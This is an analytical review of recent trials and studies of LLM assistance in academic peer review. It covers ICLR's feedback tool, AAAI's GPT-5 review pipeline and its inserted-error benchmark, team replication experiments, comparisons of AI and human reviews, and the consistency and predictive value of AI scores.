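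The researchers selected 22,467 reviews for comments. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of them and couldn't produce acceptable comments for 829, so 18,946 reviews received comments. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these. In the control group, 9.4% of reviews changed over a comparable period without prompting, so the comments led to a revision in about 17% of cases.

Reviewers left nearly three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. They may have considered the comments and rejected them, or they may never have opened them. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who finished close to the deadline.

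Revised reviews were 80 words longer than the original drafts on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with their drafts, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This probably overstates the benefit, because the sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments. The added length may also have made the revised reviews look better, as it did in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment.

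The effects later in the process were small. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for comments, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more in return. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that chance could explain.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to sharpen reviewers' own points without adding new ones, but an example in their paper shows how easily it can add them too. A reviewer complained that a method covered only image classification and not other visual tasks. The LLM advised the reviewer to ask how the authors might extend the method, and offered two sample questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer LLM-written questions about the reviewer's objection.

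In another example, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of LLMs. The system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Such corrections were rare, because the system could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The trial is therefore good evidence that an LLM can get some reviewers to be more specific, but it doesn't show that they became better at finding errors.

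### The experiment at NeurIPS 2026

Several respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to provide an approved LLM and record how reviewers use it. NeurIPS is trying this in its 2026 experiment, which compares unaided reviewing with two forms of LLM help.

This should answer some questions that ICML's experiment left open. The conference logs everything reviewers type into its LLM and everything the LLM returns, so researchers won't have to estimate use from a survey or the style of the review. They can see whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or a list of weaknesses, and how much of the answer ended up in the review. A reviewer may have help with one paper but not another, so researchers can also compare reviews by the same person. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had help.

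The experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, and people who know the conference is recording them may behave more carefully than usual. A reviewer could also use another LLM on a paper they were supposed to review alone. As at ICML, area chairs may rate a review too highly because it is fluent or long. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

### Teams that checked published studies

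Conference experiments have mostly measured how reviews look. The best evidence on how AI help affects people's ability to find errors comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to check a published study using the original data and code.

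Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, code or data themselves. The AI-assisted teams resemble reviewers who use an LLM but do their own reading, and the AI-led teams resemble reviewers who submit an LLM's opinion of a paper they haven't opened.

The teams first tried to reproduce selected results by running the original code. They then looked for errors in the code and data. An error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims. Finally, they proposed two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under different choices of method.

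| Average or share of teams | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI help made no clear difference to reproduction, speed or robustness checks. But human-only teams found about one more major error than AI-assisted teams (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7, adjusted for the event and the makeup of the teams). AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

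This result matters because journals most need their checkers to find major errors, but it is less solid than it looks. The number of errors varied a lot between human-only teams, and those that used the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group. The organisers also included studies with errors they already knew about. AI-assisted teams missed a slightly larger share of these known errors than human-only teams did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All three kinds of team did poorly, missing about 85% of the known errors on average.

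AI-led teams failed mainly by overlooking real errors. They didn't report significantly more false ones than the other teams. A reader who sees only a short, plausible list of problems can't tell how many are missing.

Brodeur and colleagues later held focus groups with 25 participants. Members of AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code or finding files, and kept control of the main ideas. They also thought it had sped up their work, although the timings show no such gain. At ICML, too, people who used an LLM believed it had helped them more than the measurements suggest.

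The study used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the LLMs reviewers have in 2026. The 37% reproduction rate is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do alone, and even in 2024 the researchers regarded it as a lower bound. It is harder to say how better LLMs would change the AI-assisted result, because they would find more of the errors that their users overlook but would also be right more often, which gives people less reason to check them.

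### Over-reliance

People over-rely on an LLM when they accept output they would have rejected if they had examined it properly. Over-reliance could explain why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. A team might ask ChatGPT to look through the code, get a reasonable list of errors and stop searching. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that some members may have felt less responsible for a task they shared with an AI. Participants became co-authors regardless of how well their team did, so they had little to lose by making less effort. A reviewer who only has to meet a minimum standard is in much the same position.

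Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer messages also found fewer errors. This counts against the explanation that relying on the LLM was the problem, since the heaviest users should then have done worst. However, the comparison involves only 35 teams, and the differences aren't statistically significant. Teams that sent more messages may also have been working harder. The number of messages is also a poor measure of reliance, since a team that accepts the first answer sends very few.

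How an LLM affects a reviewer's judgement may depend on when they consult it. A reviewer who has already written down objections can compare them with the LLM's list, while one who starts from the LLM's summary may look for problems only in the parts of the paper it mentions. Many ICML respondents recommended assessing the paper before consulting an LLM, and one wrote that "the key is to separate judgment from expression". ICML's suggested workflow, ICLR's 2027 rule and the 2025 trial all have the reviewer commit to a view before an LLM edits or comments on it.

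None of these experiments has directly tested whether it matters if reviewers see an LLM's comments before or after writing their own. Organisers could plant errors in papers and give all reviewers the same LLM, but let only half of them see its comments first. The number of errors each group found would show how much seeing the comments first helps or harms. This count would be a better measure than an area chair's rating, because a reviewer misled by the comments might still write an impressive review.

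### Loss of skill

Over-reliance on AI affects the paper under review and, if it becomes a habit, could also leave fewer people able to review well without help. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, and that heavy workloads tempt them to automate it. Doctoral students were the largest group in the ICML survey.

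Student reviewers have the most to gain from an LLM that explains unfamiliar work. They may also have the most to lose, because a student who delegates the search for flaws from the start may never learn to do it, whereas a professor usually already has. Conferences will later need some of these students as area chairs, who have to recognise when a review is wrong.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Kim and colleagues cite studies from other kinds of work in which AI help reduced people's chances to develop expertise or think critically, and others in which it helped them learn. In their own survey, 38.2% of reviewers who had used an LLM felt more engaged in reviewing and 9.1% felt less engaged. That is mildly encouraging, but reviewers can feel more engaged without learning to find errors.

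Experiments that cover a single conference can't show how LLM help affects reviewers' skills, because those skills develop over years. Researchers would have to follow new reviewers through several rounds, some with an LLM and some without, and then ask all of them to review a paper without LLM help.

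## How an official AI review is produced

A conference that commissions its own AI reviews knows which text an LLM wrote, and it can choose the model, the instructions and the privacy terms. It also has to check the output, since no reviewer is accountable for it. The best-documented case is AAAI's 2026 conference, which reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. Biswas and colleagues built the system and describe how it worked.

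In the first of AAAI's two review phases, each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. AAAI told reviewers that the AI review would contain no ratings or recommendations, so it could influence a decision only through its arguments. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase, when authors could respond to it. An LLM also summarised the discussion at the end.

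The system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total. That total leaves out the work of the people who built the system and checked its output. AAAI didn't pay for the computing because OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the credits. OpenAI's LLM wrote the reviews, so the company had an interest in the trial's success, although most of the researchers work at universities.

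AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) to use only providers that guarantee to keep submissions private and not to train on them. Under its agreement with AAAI, OpenAI kept no record of the papers or the reviews.

### From PDF to finished review

The system first reduced all images in each PDF to the same resolution, so that a paper with large figures wouldn't exceed what the LLM could take in at once. A text-recognition model called olmOCR then produced a second version of the paper as structured text, with the formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language used in mathematics. The reviewing LLM, GPT-5, received both versions, because in early tests an LLM given only the PDF had misread some equations and tables, which led to errors in its reviews.

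GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, each with its own instructions. LLMs often miss errors when asked for a general review but find more when told to look for them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an early test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 showed this pattern.

| Stage | Faults it is meant to catch | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A poorly defined problem, a doubtful gap in earlier work, or claims that go beyond the evidence | None |
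| Presentation | Unclear writing or an argument that is hard to follow | None |
| Evaluations | Weak comparisons with other methods, unsuitable data or measures, missing statistics, or results that others couldn't reproduce | Code interpreter |
| Correctness | Errors in equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Code interpreter |
| Significance | Closely related published work that the paper ignores or doesn't improve on | Web search |

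The code interpreter let GPT-5 write and run short programs, for example to test a formula with numbers. Such checks are much less thorough than rerunning a paper's experiments. GPT-5 needed the web search because its training data ended in September 2024, almost a year before the reviews. It was instructed to cite only work published at recognised venues and to disregard preprints. This rule keeps out unreviewed claims, but in a field where results usually appear first as preprints, it can also cause a review to miss the closest competing work.

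Each stage also received the results of all earlier stages, so it could build on their findings or repeat their mistakes.

After the five stages, GPT-5 combined the findings into a draft with a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. It then checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual errors and incomplete citations, and revised the draft. This check can remove a complaint that the paper plainly contradicts, but it is less likely to help when GPT-5 has misunderstood the field, because the model is checking its own work.

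Biswas and colleagues describe the instructions for each stage but withhold the exact wording so that authors can't tailor their papers to it. As a result, outsiders can't rerun the system exactly as AAAI used it.

### How much of the output a person read

The researchers ran 30% of the papers, about 6,900, through the five stages and inspected the output by hand before continuing. Reading all of it at five minutes per paper would take about 575 hours, so they probably read a sample or skimmed.

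Once the reviews were finished, a smaller LLM, o4-mini, screened them all. It checked for offensive or biased language, missing sections, and anything that revealed who the authors were. It also checked for signs that the paper raised ethical concerns or broke the conference's rules. The researchers inspected every review that o4-mini flagged for these problems. They found several papers that broke anonymity, for instance by linking to a website with the authors' names, and a few that raised ethical concerns, such as possible violations of software licences.

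But o4-mini never received the papers, so it could detect a missing summary in a review but not an incorrect description of an equation. For most reviews, GPT-5's self-criticism was therefore the only comparison with the paper before release. AAAI addresses responsibility for wrong or harmful AI reviews by pointing out that people make all the decisions. This is a safeguard only if those people notice the mistakes, and a committee member with many papers may not check.

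To examine citations more closely, the researchers ran all 1,356 references from 100 randomly chosen reviews through a citation checker made by GPTZero. It matched 1,346 to published works, marked eight as uncertain and flagged two as fake. The researchers looked up those ten themselves and found that every work existed and the only error was a wrong venue in one reference. Invented references were evidently rare in this system. The check doesn't show whether the cited works supported the points they were cited for.

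### Testing the system with inserted errors

To measure how many errors the system misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference and had a newer LLM, GPT-5.4, insert errors into the LaTeX files. Each altered version contained one error, matched to one of the five stages. An evaluation error, for example, might be a missing comparison or a wrong interpretation of the data. They kept only versions that still produced a readable paper, which left 783. Xi and colleagues had built a similar benchmark, but only for technical errors.

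The full system reviewed every altered paper. For comparison, the researchers also generated a review of each paper from a single prompt, without the system's stages. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each review identified the inserted error and had to quote the passage that did so.

| Type of error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
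| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every type of error, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it also used more computation per paper. A fairer comparison would have been a single prompt run several times with the results merged, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the stages themselves.

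Significance was the weakest area, partly because the LLM had to decide which of a long list of complaints mattered when writing the final reviews, and it dropped some it should have kept. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors (82), but the final reviews mentioned only 69.

Some of the inserted errors weren't worth catching, though. Two people independently examined a random sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should report and nine were too minor. They split on the other four. Both accepted six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. A sensible reviewer would ignore a trivial flaw, so the low score on significance may partly reflect poor test material.

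This makes the 64% hard to interpret. If the share of valid errors in the sample of 35 held for all 783, about 490 would be worth reporting. The system found 500 errors, valid and trivial combined. These could include every valid error and a few trivial ones, or every trivial error and only about 42% of the valid ones. The actual mix is presumably somewhere between, but the sample is too small to narrow the range much.

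The AI judge only had to decide whether a review mentioned the inserted error, and it seems to have done this reliably. Two other people checked 40 of its verdicts and agreed that all but one were correct. But nobody counted how many of the review's other complaints were false, so a system could raise its score by making more complaints, whether or not they were correct.

Tests on unaltered papers, by contrast, are better at measuring false alarms than missed mistakes. Experts checked whether the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged in published papers were real, but they couldn't tell how many it had missed, because nobody knows how many the papers contained.

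Inserted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A formula changed in a finished paper may contradict the proof or table next to it. An author who misunderstands something from the start can repeat the mistake consistently, leaving no contradiction to notice. GPT-5.4 also chose the errors, so a related LLM may recognise them easily. No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the benchmark can't show whether people would have found more than 64%.

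### What authors and committee members thought

AAAI attached an optional questionnaire to every review, human or AI. Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They gave 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages of AI reviews and all three disadvantages.

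| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggested improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggested improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
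| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Of the committee members who rated AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the review had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

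Respondents could also write comments, and 320 left useful ones. Their most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, which is consistent with the benchmark results. Others objected to trivial criticisms and excessive length. One author said the review tended towards "exhaustive checklists" instead of judging which problems mattered most. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers, so they did not directly save reviewers any work, and long ones gave everyone more to read.

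The survey was voluntary, and few people took part. Authors returned 575 responses about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5% of the 22,977. The respondents may have been unusually open to AI reviews, since 57.8% said they had expected them to be useful. Kim and colleagues cite another survey, in which more than 2,000 machine learning researchers were split on whether conferences should generate official AI reviews.

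Another weakness of the overall comparison is that authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, human reviews would average 0.35 and AI reviews 0.71, even though neither group saw any difference between them. This imbalance can't explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But the separate comparisons are more reliable than the combined figures.

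Respondents also knew which reviews an LLM had written. That could have prejudiced some against the AI reviews and led others to judge them leniently because they expected little. An author whose paper has just been rejected may resent the human reviewers who recommended rejection, while the AI review made no recommendation.

Verma points out that the trial didn't examine whether the human reviewers used AI themselves. Many reviewers at ICLR apparently submitted undisclosed AI reviews that autumn. If some reviewers in the trial did the same, the survey partly compared reviews from a carefully built AI system with reviews made by pasting papers into a chatbot.

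The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), the information sheet for participants, describes the study's aim as comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of the two kinds of review. The survey is decent evidence of usefulness, at least to respondents, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a confident, detailed criticism can seem accurate to someone who doesn't check it.

The trial also can't show whether AI reviews improved the conference's decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. It is not known whether the committee members who changed their minds were right to do so. A future trial could give AI reviews to a random half of the papers and have experts look for errors in the accepted ones.

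### Other official uses

Other organisers have given AI narrower jobs. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tested several systems before choosing one to review papers for soundness. This division of labour is sensible if AAAI's benchmark is a guide, because AAAI's system did best on correctness and worst on significance.

TMLR has a strong reason to want the help. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, reports that the journal used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives as many in 19, roughly three times the rate. Jessica also describes a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers make noisier decisions, which leads authors to submit more careless papers in the hope of getting lucky. A low-effort check would give authors less reason to submit careless papers if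 it reliably caught serious flaws, but not if it missed many of them.

Medical imaging also has an AI reviewer trial. *AI Reviewer (AIR) Trial for Responsible, Secure, and Efficient Peer Review*, a 2025 editorial by Wang, Çukur and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, cites rising submissions, increasingly complex papers and a shortage of reviewers.

ICLR screened papers for its 2026 conference with AI-text detectors and with software that extracted each paper's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign-language title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again. ICLR rejected a paper for invented references only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could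 appeal.

ICLR's human checks were much more thorough than AAAI's, which makes sense because a false alarm from ICLR's software could have led to a paper's rejection, whereas a mistaken AI review at AAAI was one opinion among at least three. ICLR's approach took up the time of area chairs and program chairs, who already had an unusually heavy workload that year.

AI tools can also check reviews. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for conferences on language processing, is testing a tool called REVAS that flags reviews that seem to depart from its guidelines. In *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, ACL Rolling Review warns that a flagged review may be fine and an unflagged one may be poor. The flags are only suggestions, as was the AI feedback in the ICLR 2025 trial.

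NeurIPS 2026 offers authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool but doesn't use it in reviewing, and says that reviewers and chairs can't see it. This limits the harm from a wrong comment, because only the authors see it, and they are the people most likely to recognise the mistake. But authors can also ignore a correct comment, leaving reviewers to find the problem themselves.

Publishers were working on automated checks before these trials. Verma notes that they have worked on software to detect plagiarism and flaws in methods since at least the 2010s. Such a tool looks for one kind of problem, and an editor can usually verify a match by comparing two passages. A full AI review may raise a dozen objections of different kinds, and checking them properly can require the expert reading that the journal was short of.

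## Whether AI reviews are as good as human reviews

A good review can find real errors, make few false claims, judge how much a paper matters, predict the decision, or help the authors improve their work. Most comparisons of AI and human reviews measure only one or two of these qualities, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In AAAI's survey, for example, respondents thought AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but focused too much on minor ones.

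### Finding errors without raising false alarms

LLMs are now very good at finding errors that experimenters have planted. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that they contained deliberate flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has extended the experiment to 15 LLMs, according to a Polish news report, Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most flaws, 96%, and even the weakest LLM found more than half. The LLMs might have seen discussions of the 2008 papers in training, but detection reached 99% in another test on 58 trials published in 2026.

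Nihar Shah points out in the same report that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had told them to list every flaw, whereas an LLM doesn't stop looking. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of noticing any given flaw, together they would find 61% of the flaws. In practice they would find fewer, because they tend to notice the same obvious ones, and the gap between them and the LLM would still be large.

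A high detection rate is less useful if it comes with many false alarms. The project page for CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool from Carnegie Mellon University, compares three public tools on 78 papers. It gives each tool's precision, the share of its criticisms that the benchmark counts as valid. The approximate figures in the last two columns come from multiplying precision by the number of criticisms.

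| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Valid criticisms | Other criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The tool with the best precision made the fewest valid criticisms. An author with weeks to revise might prefer OpenAIReview and discard the bad points, while an area chair with a dozen papers might prefer the short list from CMU's tool. Any reviewer, human or AI, faces this trade-off between precision and the number of valid criticisms. CMU's researchers tested their own tool, so the exact ranking needs independent confirmation.

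### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The boldest claim for AI reviewing comes from two Harvard University researchers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares an LLM with human reviewers who worked under unusually good conditions. The study is an October working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics advice on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose a reviewer from another university, whom the service pays well to read the whole anonymised paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134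 human reviews (ten manuscripts had two reviewers).

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the paper and the guidelines that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5, an LLM from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews. It first selected the relevant topics from a list of seven, such as methods, framing or figures, based on the paper alone, so that neither review would lose marks for ignoring figures in a paper that had none. It then ranked the two reviews overall and on each topic, and scored each review from 0 to 10. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that an AI had written one review in each.

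| Judge | Comparisons | AI review preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reviews | 134 | 134 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5, also reading the manuscript | 134 | at least 132 (99%) |
| Three former editors, ten pairs each | 30 | 26 (87%) |

The AI reviews also had higher average ratings on all seven topics and cited no invented sources. Their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate, but if an AI review made three times as many claims as a human one, it would contain about as many false ones.

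The 30 judgements show that the editors preferred the AI reviews, but are too few to measure how strongly. If all 30 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share favouring the AI reviews would be about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the three editors judged the same ten pairs.

The result was awkward for King, who directs the institute that runs rapidPeer. He told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*).

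### Whether the judges simply preferred AI writing

LLMs can prefer text that other LLMs have written, so an AI judge might reward an AI review for its style. To guard against this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, GPT-5.5. They also showed it each pair of reviews in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same review both times, so a review couldn't win just because the judge read it first.

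The researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, in a separate test, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both tests, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). Because a fluent review can be generic or wrong, the researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

These tests answer part of the criticism in *The Machine Starts*, an essay by the political scientist Musgrave. Musgrave objects that the judges saw only the reviews, so they could assess form but not scholarship, and that King and Worthington had no test to separate style from substance. The rewritten reviews were such a test, and *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) also describes the later check in which GPT-5.5 read the manuscript. But if the editors worked without the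 papers, as Musgrave says, then the judges least likely to share an LLM's tastes could not tell which criticisms were correct.

Musgrave also objects to the judges comparing the reviews topic by topic, which rewards a review that covers everything. A good human reviewer may instead concentrate on the one or two problems that decide whether the paper succeeds. This objection is harder to answer because restyling such a review or matching its length doesn't add the missing topics. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, so this standard was fair to the people who took part, but it may not suit a journal editor who wants to know what matters most.

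GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 comparisons, which is a reason for caution. Even if Claude wrote better reviews on average, a few of the expert reviews would probably be better than Claude's. If GPT-5.5 had preferred the AI reviews as often as the editors did, it would have chosen them about 116 times. Its judgments may be more consistent than the editors', or it may be responding to some feature that all the AI reviews share.

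Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, gathers further objections from researchers who read the paper's appendix. One is that an LLM generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody compared those criteria with ones written by people. Dolan describes the seven topics as rapidPeer's own, which would weaken this objection. Another objection is that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative. King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative studies, but if there were only a few, the result is weak evidence about qualitative research. The editors may also have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects, which would limit how well they could judge accuracy. However, editors often have to use reviews of work outside their specialty.

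Two differences between the reviewers could also have affected the result. The human reviewers could consult supplementary files that Claude didn't have. Claude's training data may have included later publications, possibly including the finished version of a paper that rapidPeer had received as a draft in 2019. King and Worthington tested whether this second difference had an effect.

The study did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers, or what would happen to science if many journals switched to AI reviews. It also did not test whether AI reviews help editors choose what to publish, since rapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The study is good evidence that a strong LLM can write advice that experienced editors prefer to an expert's, but such advice is only part of what a journal needs.

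### Two medical journals with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of AI and human reviews from 2026, both using manuscripts at medical journals. In one, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors of a cardiology journal rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews an AI had written.

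| | King and Worthington | *BMJ Open* | Cardiology journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 124 | 119 | 40 |
| AI reviewer | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini |
| What the study compared | Preference and ratings on seven topics | Detail and variety of the points raised | Ratings on seven criteria |
| Better reviews | AI | Human | AI on five criteria |

The quality of the human reviewers can't explain why King and Worthington's result was so much better for AI. Their reviewers were well paid and highly rated, so they should have been harder to beat than ordinary journal reviewers. The field alone is also an unlikely explanation, since the two medical comparisons had conflicting results.

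The choice of LLM probably matters a lot. In the test on clinical trials, LLMs detected anywhere from just over half of the flaws to 96%. "ChatGPT" can mean anything from a weak free model to one of the strongest available, and King and Worthington ran Claude at its highest reasoning setting. A result for one LLM may not hold for another, or for the same product a year later.

The prompt seems to matter less, at least for King and Worthington's measures, because Claude also did better than the human reviewers when it was given only the reviewers' guidelines. It can matter more for finding errors, since AAAI's staged system caught more inserted errors than a single prompt did.

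How each study defined a good review may matter as much as which LLM it tested. An editor may prefer a clear, well-organised report over one that makes more varied points. The results also depend on which human reviewer the LLM is compared with. CMU reports that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. Beating the best of several reviewers is harder than beating a single reviewer, and GPT-5.2 is older than Claude Opus 4.8, so this figure is compatible with a much higher success rate in King and Worthington's test.

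None of these studies changed one factor while keeping the others the same. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on the 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts and counting the points the same way would show how much of the disagreement comes from the LLM.

### Whether an AI reviewer gives the same score twice

An AI reviewer should give the same paper the same score every time. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) says in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study, that the most consistent LLM, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

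Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, though Voss presents this result as a failure of basic reproducibility. If every paper had the same chance of receiving its usual score in a given run, that chance would have to be about 94% to produce ten identical scores 56.5% of the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Depending on the LLM, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. A one-point difference can still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

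This can't be compared directly with the disagreement between NeurIPS committees, because those committees were made up of different people, while the Auckland team ran the same LLM repeatedly. The closest human equivalent would be one reviewer who read the same paper ten times and forgot it after each reading.

Switching to a different LLM can change a paper's score far more than rerunning the same one. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Their average ratings ranged from 3.95, a borderline reject, to 8.43, close to an accept. They also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A journal that switched LLMs could therefore change which papers look best, even if it adjusted the scores to make both LLMs equally strict.

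Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer who rejected every paper would be perfectly consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used LLMs to grade research by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But at the later stages of grading, Astra's results matched across runs partly because no submission had passed the earlier stages.

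Claude was slightly more consistent than Astra on individual grading items. It still did worse overall because a submission had to pass every item at a stage, so one changed answer could reverse the result. If a decision depended on ten items and each independently stayed the same 95% of the time, all ten would stay the same only about 60% of the time. Conferences that turn a long checklist into an accept or reject decision would face the same problem.

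### Whether AI scores predict decisions

An AI score that agreed with reviewers' eventual decisions could help organisers sort papers before people read them. An LLM could rank papers in the same order as reviewers while rating every paper three points too high, so *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) measures the level of the scores separately from the ranking.

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a reviewing tool called AIPR on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Georgantas has an email address at the tool's own domain and so has an interest in the result, but fixed the hypotheses and the main measure before comparing any scores with decisions. AIPR prompts an LLM to score each paper from 0 to 100 on five qualities and combines them as follows:

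overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

Novelty and applicability make up 70% of AIPR's score, and rigour makes up only 17%. The score therefore measures something close to general appeal, and a high score doesn't mean that a paper's proofs are correct.

The main result is an AUROC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The table shows how often ICLR rejected the papers in each score range. Georgantas chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so the rejection rate for the whole sample is 50%.

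| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected by ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 90% |
| 64–66 | 52 | 77% |
| 67–69 | 56 | 45% |
| 70–71 | 49 | 35% |
| 72–81 | 84 | 18% |

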